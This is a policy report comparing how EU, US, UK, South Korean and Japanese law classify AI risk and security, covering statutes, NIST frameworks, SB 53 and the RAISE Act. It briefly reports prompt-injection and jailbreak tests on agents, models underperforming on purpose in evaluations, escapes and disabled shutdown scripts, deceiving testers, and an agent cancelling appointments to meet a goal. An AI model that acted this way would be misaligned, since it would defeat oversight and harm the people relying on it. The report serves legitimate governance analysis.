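A separate programme is producing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, including seventeen for specific product types, such as browsers, firewalls and routers. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request joint standards that would let a company satisfy both the AI Act and the product laws listed in its first annex. The Cyber Resilience Act isn't on that list, so the CV company could end up following two security standards for a single declaration.

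### Security outside the high-risk class

A product's AI class decides whether Article 15 applies, but has little effect on whether the Cyber Resilience Act does.

| Product | Article 15? | Cyber Resilience Act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed program that ranks CVs | Yes | Yes |
| Website that ranks CVs | Yes | Probably not |
| Installed program that only sorts CVs into a searchable database | No | Yes |
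| Installed coding assistant | No | Yes |
| Diagnostic software that is a high-risk medical device | Yes | No |

If an update makes the CV database rank applicants, the program moves into the high-risk class. Its maker, who already had to provide secure settings and updates, must then also show that the program is protected against attacks such as poisoned training data. The maker must also meet the accuracy and robustness requirements, which a cybersecurity declaration cannot satisfy.

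*Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that limiting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to high-risk systems matters less than it seems, because other EU cybersecurity laws already cover most of the same elements. This is largely true of ordinary security. For example, the maker of a coding assistant must assess the risks of its foreseeable use, and an honest assessment would include malicious instructions hidden in the code the assistant reads.

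The argument is weaker for attacks on the model. The Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are general and don't mention data poisoning or adversarial examples, so the maker of a system outside the high-risk class could more easily overlook them. A chatbot used only through a browser may fall under neither Article 15 nor the Cyber Resilience Act, although NIS 2 can cover the company behind it as a cloud provider.

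### Would fewer laws work better?

Several studies have looked at how these laws overlap. Canavese and colleagues compared what the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the Cybersecurity Act, NIS 2 and the EU's law on radio equipment require on risk management, notification and certification. They then applied all five laws to the power plant, a drone delivery service and an AI system that helps doctors make decisions.

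They found many shared principles but different terms, responsible parties and timetables. A certificate that counts under the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't establish compliance with NIS 2 or the radio law. They propose, among other things, a single certificate that would count under several laws, one EU cybersecurity framework that maps each control to the legal duties it meets, and a simpler risk process for small companies. The study shows where the laws' written duties overlap, but it didn't measure what compliance costs a hospital or drone company.

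Nannini and colleagues sorted AI agents into nine kinds, such as recruitment and coding, and matched their actions to the laws they trigger. A recruitment agent triggers the AI Act's high-risk rules because it ranks people, while a coding agent can trigger the Cyber Resilience Act if its code ends up in a product. They mainly advise listing every action, data flow, connected system and affected person before trying to classify anything. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements, and coordination between laws wouldn't fix that.

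A study published by the European Parliament criticized the overlaps more harshly. According to Ashurst's *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*, the study found that they discourage companies from adopting AI, delay products and make compliance uneven between member states, with small companies worst affected. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* describes the study's short-, medium- and long-term recommendations, which aim to reduce friction while keeping protections for rights and safety.

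There is also a good case for keeping the laws separate. In *AI algorithms under scrutiny*, Beltrán (2025), of Spain's data-protection agency, treats the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and two other digital laws as layers that reinforce one another. Her comparison of definitions helps to explain why. The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm, while the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS 2 define it in terms of incidents. A law built around incidents could easily miss a CV tool that quietly rejects older applicants, because the tool does harm without any incident.

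The Digital Omnibus takes a similar position on product laws in general. Its explanatory text says the AI Act's requirements cover risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency, and complement product law without duplicating it.

Merging the statutes would probably help the CV company less than merging the paperwork. Article 12 already lets it use one declaration and, in most cases, one assessment procedure. The company still faces difficulties because the AI security standard is late, the status of online services is unclear, and the hospital that buys the tool has to ask for its own evidence under NIS 2. A shared standard and a certificate that required testing for AI-specific attacks would address much of this without removing protections that only one of the laws provides.

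## How does the United States classify AI risk without a general AI law?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool in the US has no national list of high-risk uses to check it against, although anti-discrimination law still covers the hiring decisions. Federal agencies classify AI risks in voluntary guidance. California and New York have passed laws with binding definitions, but these cover only catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

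### Attempts to override state law

Congress can pass a statute that overrides state law, a power called pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directing his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so California's law took effect on schedule in January 2026.

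Members of Congress made several more proposals in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first bipartisan draft, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

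That wording would probably suspend the California and New York laws, which regulate the companies that develop models. A state law on how employers use hiring software would be more likely to survive. The draft would also extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That act shields companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats.

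In September, Senate negotiators considered a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators also debated a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A duty of care doesn't classify risks by itself, because someone still has to decide which harms a reasonable developer should prevent.

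In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other AI harms (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). She and Republican Mike Rounds asked the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and AI-related cyber threats, in a letter announced in *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. On 19 November, three House members still had only an outline of AI safety legislation, published by Sara Jacobs's office as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

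The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace state laws or set a minimum that states can exceed. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary on Cantwell's principles, argues that it must replace them because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A letter from a coalition of advocacy groups, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), instead asks Congress to let states go further than federal law. It also asks for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

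The argument that state AI laws form a patchwork is fairly weak for frontier models at the moment, because New York rewrote its definitions to match California's. It would be stronger if other states chose different thresholds. It is also stronger for laws on particular uses, such as Colorado's 2024 AI law, which had its own high-risk class for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado's lawmakers postponed that law before it took effect.

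### Who suffers the harm

The best-known federal classification is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2023. It sorts harms by who or what suffers them:

- **People.** This group covers individuals, communities and society, with harms that range from injury and lost rights to discrimination and damage to democratic participation.
- **Organisations.** A company may suffer a security breach, lose money or damage its reputation.
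- **Ecosystems.** The harm spreads through connected systems, such as supply chains and global finance, or affects the natural environment.

One event can cause all three kinds of harm. If the hospital group's assistant leaks patient records, the patients lose their privacy and the hospitals face lawsuits. If the hospitals then shut down a booking system that other clinics depend on, the harm spreads to those clinics too.

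NIST's grouping helps a company remember to count harm to outsiders as well as to itself. It gives little information about causes, so a stolen password and a badly trained model can fall into the same category. TC260's framework sorts mainly by source, so it separates causes better.

The framework then divides risk management into four functions. Under *govern*, the hospital group decides who is responsible for the assistant and who can switch it off. Under *map*, it describes where the assistant will work, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Under *measure*, it tests the assistant, for example by checking how often urgent appointments are postponed. Under *manage*, it decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and prepares for failures. Governing applies throughout the other three functions, and NIST expects organisations to repeat the cycle as a system changes.

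NIST's framework defines risk by probability and severity, as the EU AI Act does, but it provides no scale and sets no limit on acceptable risk. Two hospitals could follow the framework, find the same error rate and reach different decisions about launching the assistant.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A profile applies a general framework to a particular technology or sector. This one lists twelve risks alphabetically, so their order does not reflect their seriousness. The last column below shows whether each risk threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems.

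| Risk | What it covers | Cybersecurity risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No, but a national security risk |
| Confabulation | False output that the model presents confidently | No |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, or advice on self-harm | No |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses about people | Partly |
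| Environmental impacts | Energy use and other effects of computing | No |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Unfair results, or output that becomes too uniform | No |
| Human-AI configuration | People trust a system too much, or become attached to it | No |
| Information integrity | Disinformation and loss of trust in true information | No |
| Information security | Easier cyber-attacks, and attacks on AI systems | Yes |
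| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works or trade secrets | Partly, if secrets leak |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | No |
| Value chain and component integration | Flawed or untraceable data, models and software from suppliers | Partly |

The information security entry covers AI as both a tool for attacks and a target of them, but loss of control isn't among the profile's twelve risks. NIST included only risks for which it already had empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That limit was defensible in 2024 but is harder to defend now, because the profile has no obvious place for the escapes and disabled shutdown scripts that TC260's 2026 framework cites.

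The list could also change for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the main framework. Three of the profile's risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover much the same subjects.

### One security outcome, read three ways

NIST's Cyber AI Profile connects AI to the Cybersecurity Framework, which many American organisations already use to plan their security. Version 2.0 of that framework, from February 2024, groups the desired results of security work under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each result, the Cyber AI Profile adds considerations and suggests a priority in each of its three focus areas.

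The profile is a draft. NIST published a preliminary version in December 2025, took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned a fuller public draft before any final version.

The entry on access permissions, coded PR.AA-05, is a good example of the method. In the Cybersecurity Framework, it calls on an organisation to set, enforce and review permissions, and to give each user only the access that a task needs. The hospital group could apply it to all three focus areas:

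| Focus area | What limited access could mean for the hospitals |
| --- | --- |
| Securing AI systems | The booking assistant can change the calendar but can't open medical records |
| Using AI for defence | A security tool can block a suspicious login by itself, but needs approval to disconnect a ward |
| Resisting AI-enabled attacks | A receptionist whom a cloned voice tricks into giving up a password has little access to lose |

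The main advantage of building on the older framework is that the hospitals can add the AI questions to reviews they already carry out, without creating a new security department. The disadvantage is that the profile, like that framework, is about cybersecurity. An assistant that gives some patients later appointments because of biased data hasn't violated anyone's permissions, so the hospitals would have to find that problem through the AI Risk Management Framework.

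Both documents describe results and leave the technical details open. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommended that NIST or an industry body agree on the most important activities for frontier developers and write a detailed catalogue of measures, or "controls". NIST began part of this work in August 2025, when it proposed adapting its existing catalogue of security controls to several kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents.

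### What the government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST but covers a much shorter list of risks. It tests whether models can help with cyber-attacks and with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for security weaknesses, backdoors and covert malicious behaviour in AI systems, especially foreign ones. American developers submit their models voluntarily.

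Its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek shows how it measures some of these risks. Testers planted malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the instructions than those built on leading American models. In another test, which used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

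CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This American security evaluation therefore covers political content, as China's standard does. But it tests for a foreign government's views, while China's standard restricts what domestic services may tell the public.

Results like these depend heavily on how hard the testers try. In January 2025, before it changed its name, the institute tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. After the testers developed new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81 percent of the time. A regulator might have put the same agent in a different risk class after the second test. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation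 catch up?* (2026) argues more generally that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's testing.

The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy makes sense, because publishing a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help people make weapons. But without even a list of the risks the framework covers, outsiders can't compare it with NIST's profile or California's law, or tell whether a model that passed was tested for the risks that worry them.

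### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first frontier AI safety statute in the United States, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

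SB 53's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. For example, training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that this model has high-impact capabilities, but SB 53 wouldn't apply to it.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and the way it comes about. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model must also do at least one of the following:

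- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyber-attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Because both parts of the definition must be met, it leaves out some very serious harms. The table applies it to five invented cases.

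| What the developer foresees | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Large enough, and a listed route |
| An agent attacks a hospital network by itself and 10 patients die | No | Too few people, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion |
| A medical chatbot recommends wrong doses, and 60 patients die over a year | No | Many separate incidents, and no listed route |
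| A criminal directs a model step by step through an attack that destroys $2 billion of property | Probably not | A person is supervising the attack |
| A model repeats weapons information that is freely available elsewhere | No | The law excludes such information |

The most surprising omission from SB 53 is a cyber-attack by a criminal who uses AI as a tool. The law covers models that only help people with weapons, but it covers cyber-attacks mainly when the model itself attacks without meaningful oversight. The EU's code of practice has no such condition and counts a model that makes human attackers more effective as a cyber offence risk.

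SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is clearer than the EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" because it specifies a number of victims, but developers still have to judge which risks are foreseeable and material. The law sets no minimum probability, so a company could consider a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe immaterial and the state's attorney general could disagree.

California's law also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering, including by insiders. The EU has a similar cybersecurity duty for models with systemic risk, but California only requires developers to describe their own practices and sets no minimum level of protection.

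### How New York came to match it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025 with its own definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendments made it similar to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
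| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Routes to harm | Weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, evading control | Weapons, unsupervised crimes | The same as SB 53 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training compute | Revenue above $500 million |
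| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |

The amendments lowered the minimum number of victims, so New York's classification now includes smaller disasters. They also removed the ban on release, which was the strictest consequence of the original classification. The remaining differences are mostly in enforcement. For example, New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and it gives them less time to report incidents.

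Because New York copied California's definitions, companies don't have to classify the same model twice, but any mistakes carry over too: if California's cyber-attack route is too narrow, so is New York's. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. California's technology department must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

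### A hazard scale borrowed from nuclear safety

Both states define a single class of catastrophic risk and don't grade the risks within it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy proposal from November 2026, would have the federal government set graded hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts the proposal, which has no named author, and it is hard to judge how much political support the plan has.

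NIST would set the levels together with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the leading AI companies would then check the safeguards while models were still in development, much as bank examiners work inside large banks. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also need independent testing before use.

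The proposal borrows from two existing scales. One is the Department of Energy's scale, which sorts the department's nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident could have significant consequences beyond the site at a category 1 facility, across the site at a category 2 facility, and only locally at a category 3 facility. To assign a category, staff compare the amount of each radioactive material with published thresholds, assuming that nothing would contain a release.

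The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define biosafety levels 1 to 4, which match a laboratory's precautions to the microbe and the work. Level 1 is suitable for harmless strains of *E. coli*. Work with Ebola requires level 4, where staff wear full-body air-supplied suits or handle the virus in sealed cabinets.

An AI scale based on the nuclear one would grade models by what they could do if their safeguards failed. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a limit defined this way a capability threshold and distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm in numbers. For rare disasters, capability is the better basis for a scale because it requires no estimate of likelihood. Grading by capability also prevents developers from lowering a model's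 level by promising good safeguards.

The best argument for the proposal is that developers currently write their own scales, even under the EU's code of practice. Examiners could enforce a common scale, and courts could compare a company's conduct with it. In its September letter, the coalition similarly demanded that the government, not the companies, set safety standards.

Other researchers have compared AI with older dangerous technologies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research as "security-critical" sectors. These comparisons support asking AI companies for a similar level of assurance,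 but they don't establish that anyone can measure a model's hazard as reliably as a quantity of plutonium.

The main difficulty is measuring a model's level. Unlike the mass of a piece of plutonium, a model's test results can depend on the tester's effort. Attacks on the Claude agent succeeded far more often when testers tried harder. Some models also deliberately underperform in tests, and a model's level could go out of date within weeks if someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools.

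The safeguards are another problem. No one can recall every copy of an open model, whereas a laboratory can seal a virus in a cabinet. Developers know reasonable precautions against theft of the weights, but nobody has yet shown which precautions would be enough to prevent loss of control of a highly capable model. The top level might therefore have to prohibit some development until someone does. The proposal doesn't address this, and it doesn't specify the number of levels or the test results that would put a model in each.

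A single number could also hide important differences between models. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws but weak in biology needs different protections from one with the opposite abilities. Separate levels for weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control would avoid this and let the agencies start where the tests are best. Cyber-attacks are probably the easiest place to begin, because testers can watch whether a model breaks into a practice network, but can't safely let it help someone release a pathogen.

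## How do the UK, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India classify AI risk?

Of these five countries, only South Korea has a general AI law that sorts systems into risk classes. The UK and India mostly apply older laws to AI. Japan has an AI statute with no risk classes and no fines, and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks. All five have binding cybersecurity laws, but these were mostly designed around networks and essential services and cover AI unevenly.

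### The UK's research areas

UK law has no list of AI risks and no high-risk class. The government defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). The definition includes everything that engineers would divide between safety and security, but it doesn't sort or rank the harms. Rough notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

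The UK government generally leaves AI to existing regulators. A 2023 white paper gave them five principles: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament in January by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, says the rules that already apply to AI include those on data protection, competition, equality and online safety. An MP later asked about independent safety assessments for AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied in April, in an answer also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that nearly all AI should be regulated at the point of use.

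Under this approach, nobody has to decide whether the CV-ranking tool is high-risk. Equality law applies if the tool unfairly rejects older applicants, and data-protection law covers its use of applicants' personal details. This avoids some of the EU's arguments about whether a searchable database counts as a ranking tool. But the approach works less well when no regulator is clearly responsible for a harm, or when the company that caused the harm isn't the one that used the tool.

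In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of members of both houses of the UK Parliament, found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. An employer could then be liable for bias that only the developer of its CV tool could have found.

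The closest thing to an official list of the gravest risks is the research agenda that the AI Security Institute published in 2025. It has six areas of risk:

- **Cyber misuse:** people use AI to attack computer systems.
- **Dual-use science:** AI helps with chemistry or biology that could also produce weapons.
- **Criminal misuse:** people use AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.
- **Autonomous systems:** AI acts outside human control, for example by copying itself.
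- **Human influence:** AI manipulates people or changes their beliefs.
- **Societal resilience:** widespread use of AI creates new weaknesses, for instance in essential services.

The institute also researches remedies, such as safeguards against misuse and ways to control a model that can't be trusted. Its list of research areas covers the four risks named in the EU's code of practice, except for radiological and nuclear weapons, and adds ordinary crime. Unlike the EU's classes, these research areas have no legal consequences, so an alarming result in the institute's cyber tests doesn't make a model unlawful to sell.

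The institute also has no legal right to test a model, so it has to negotiate for access, which a regulator with statutory powers wouldn't need to do. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) described several weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models.

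### From a British code to a European standard

The UK has more detailed guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles follow the stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and disposal. They cover areas such as supplier security, testing, updates and monitoring the system's behaviour.

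The code classifies by role as well as by stage. A developer builds or adapts a model or system, a system operator runs it, and a data custodian controls the data it uses. For the hospital chatbot, the developer would document the training data and test for attacks, and the hospital would limit the chatbot's access and watch for odd behaviour. One company can have several of these roles.

The code's 13 principles mainly protect AI systems from attack and do little to stop people from using AI for fraud. The code also doesn't grade systems by danger, so a film recommender and a medical chatbot start with the same principles, though a risk assessment should lead to stronger measures for the chatbot.

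The code has become influential abroad through ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies and governments. ETSI based a technical specification on the code in April 2025 and had turned it into a full European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. Like the code, the standard is voluntary. It is separate from prEN 18282, the delayed standard for Article 15 of the AI Act, so a company can't assume that following EN 304 223 gives it a presumption of conformity with the Act. But EN 304 223 does give British and European companies a common set of security measures that buyers can write into contracts.

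### AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK's binding cybersecurity rules for essential services date from 2018, when it was still in the EU. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, would update and extend them. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe the bill's first version. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered changes made by the House of Lords on 24 November 2026, and it still described the legislation as proposed on 28 November.

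The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill classifies organisations by the services they provide, as NIS 2 does. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill adds data centres, including their power, cooling and security systems, as essential services. The law firm considers the bill narrower than NIS 2 and less prescriptive about what organisations must do.

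Adding data centres brings the bill closer to AI, because developers train and run large models in them. But a data centre's duties are to keep its facility and systems secure. It could meet those duties while a model running there deceived its testers or wrote malware for a customer.

In his October statement, Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill so that "AI cyber and loss of control risks" were better understood and protected against. He mentioned reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and learning from AI incidents. He also announced plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 government departments.

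One week after the statement, on 19 October, the government put forward an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring. The details would follow in secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under powers in an Act) after the government had consulted industry.

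Those details will determine how much of the risk the law covers. If a hospital's AI booking agent shortens the waiting list by cancelling appointments, staff may have temporarily lost control of it, but nobody broke into anything and every system kept running. A rule written for cybersecurity incidents could leave this out, while one that also covered loss of control or near misses could include it.

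Some members of the Lords thought the bill was too weak even for conventional attacks. The Lords' National Resilience Committee warned that it falls short of the security standards the country needs, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The committee wanted a wider scope and regulators with enough resources to enforce the rules. The bill has been in development for more than five years, and AI rules must wait for it because they have to fit into its framework.

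### What MPs want the government to define

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth*. The report lists ten gaps in UK law, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Others include the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and stop a model's release. The committee also wants independent checks on companies' safety claims, and stronger safeguards before a release that can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

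Definitions are a sensible place to start because several of the other proposals depend on them. Suppose the institute finds that a new model can take over a small company's network without human help, and the developer considers this acceptable but the institute doesn't. No legal threshold currently exists to settle the question, and the committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. Even a new power to stop the release would be hard to use fairly without a stated level of risk that triggers it.

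The committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. This goes further than the EU's code of practice, under which each developer sets its own risk tiers. California's definition of catastrophe gives a number of victims and an amount of damage but no minimum probability. A British minister defining *acceptable* risk would have to address probability too, which would be difficult because few politicians would want to announce an acceptable chance of a disaster.

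A legal definition would also have limited reach. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models, and that open-weight models are difficult to control after release. Britain could set conditions for selling a service to British customers, but it couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded. Partly for this reason, the committee calls for an international convention on AI safety as well as domestic measures, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

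The UK government hasn't ruled out new legislation, but it hasn't committed to a general law on frontier AI. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Woollacott (2026). He also called it "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major cyber-attack similar to Australia's recent healthcare breach. His tone had changed since April, when he emphasised regulating AI at the point of use, but the only legislative change under way was the amendment to the cyber bill.

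### South Korea's three classes

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main duties fall on three classes of AI, which can overlap.

| Class | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-impact AI | It works in a listed area and could significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights | Manage risks, explain results where technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
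| Generative AI | It produces content such as text, sound or images | Tell users that the service uses AI, and label its output |
| High-performance AI | Its training used at least 10^26 operations, and it meets further conditions | Assess and reduce risks throughout its life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents |

South Korea's high-impact areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, public services, the assessment of schoolchildren and police use of biometric data. Many of these areas also appear in the EU AI Act, under which a listed use is high-risk unless the company can rely on an exemption. The Korean definition itself covers only those systems in listed areas that could have a significant effect.

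A tool that ranks job applicants would probably qualify under the Korean Act, because it works in a listed area and affects who gets a job. The hospital assistant that reschedules appointments is harder to classify. It would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk class, but the Korean Act lists healthcare more broadly, and the assistant could endanger a patient by postponing an urgent appointment. Its maker would therefore have to consider seriously whether it qualifies.

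In South Korea, companies must determine in advance whether their AI is high-impact. They can ask the science ministry to confirm this, which should help with borderline cases. Under the EU's exemption, a company documents its own reasoning without knowing whether the authorities will agree.

The Act's duties fall on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that only uses the CV tool to hire its own staff would probably count as a user and have no duties under the Act, whereas the EU does give such employers duties. An applicant who wants to know why the tool rejected them may therefore have to ask its maker, with whom they have no relationship.

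South Korea's high-performance class starts with a training-compute threshold, as do the EU's systemic-risk class and California's law. The implementing decree also requires the system to use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. A large model that is harmless or out of date should therefore fall outside the class. But these conditions require the judgement that a compute threshold was supposed to avoid, and they could let a developer argue that its model isn't dangerous before anyone has tested it thoroughly.

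South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so a large developer has more to fear from an order to correct a problem. A company would normally receive such an order for neglecting its duties on high-impact AI, and be fined only if it ignored the order. It can be fined directly for failing to tell users about AI. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

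The Act's main duties for high-impact AI do not include a separate cybersecurity requirement like the EU's Article 15. Ordinary intrusions fall under older laws, mainly the Network Act, which requires online service providers to protect their systems and prohibits unauthorised access. The Network Act applies if an attacker breaks into the CV company's servers and alters its training data. But if the attacker publishes false data that the company then collects itself, there may be no break-in to punish, and the company's general duty to manage risks is more relevant. The AI Basic Act does not cover AI used solely for national defence or security.

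### Japan separates AI promotion from cyber defence

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, has no risk classes. It set up a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister and requires a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025. Companies have a general responsibility to cooperate with government measures. The government can investigate cases where improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and can give guidance and advice, but the Act contains no fines.

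The classification is in the AI Guidelines for Business, which the industry and communications ministries first published in April 2024. The guidelines divide companies into developers, providers and business users. They give all three a common set of principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and security, and then add advice for each role. An annex from the 2025 edition sorts the risks themselves into technical and social ones:

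| Type | Where the risk arises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Training and input | An attacker poisons the training data |
| Technical | Output | A chatbot invents a dose, or a hiring tool favours men |
| Technical | After a problem occurs | Nobody can explain why the system made its decision |
| Social | Ethics and law | The system mishandles personal information, or causes an accident |
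| Social | Economic activity | Workers lose their jobs, or a company's secrets leak |
| Social | Information | False content spreads and damages democracy |
| Social | Environment | Data centres use large amounts of energy |

The table resembles China's framework more than the EU's law because it starts with flaws in the technology and then covers effects on society. It has no equivalent of China's five grades. Each company must decide how serious a risk is and how much effort it deserves, which the guidelines describe as a risk-based approach.

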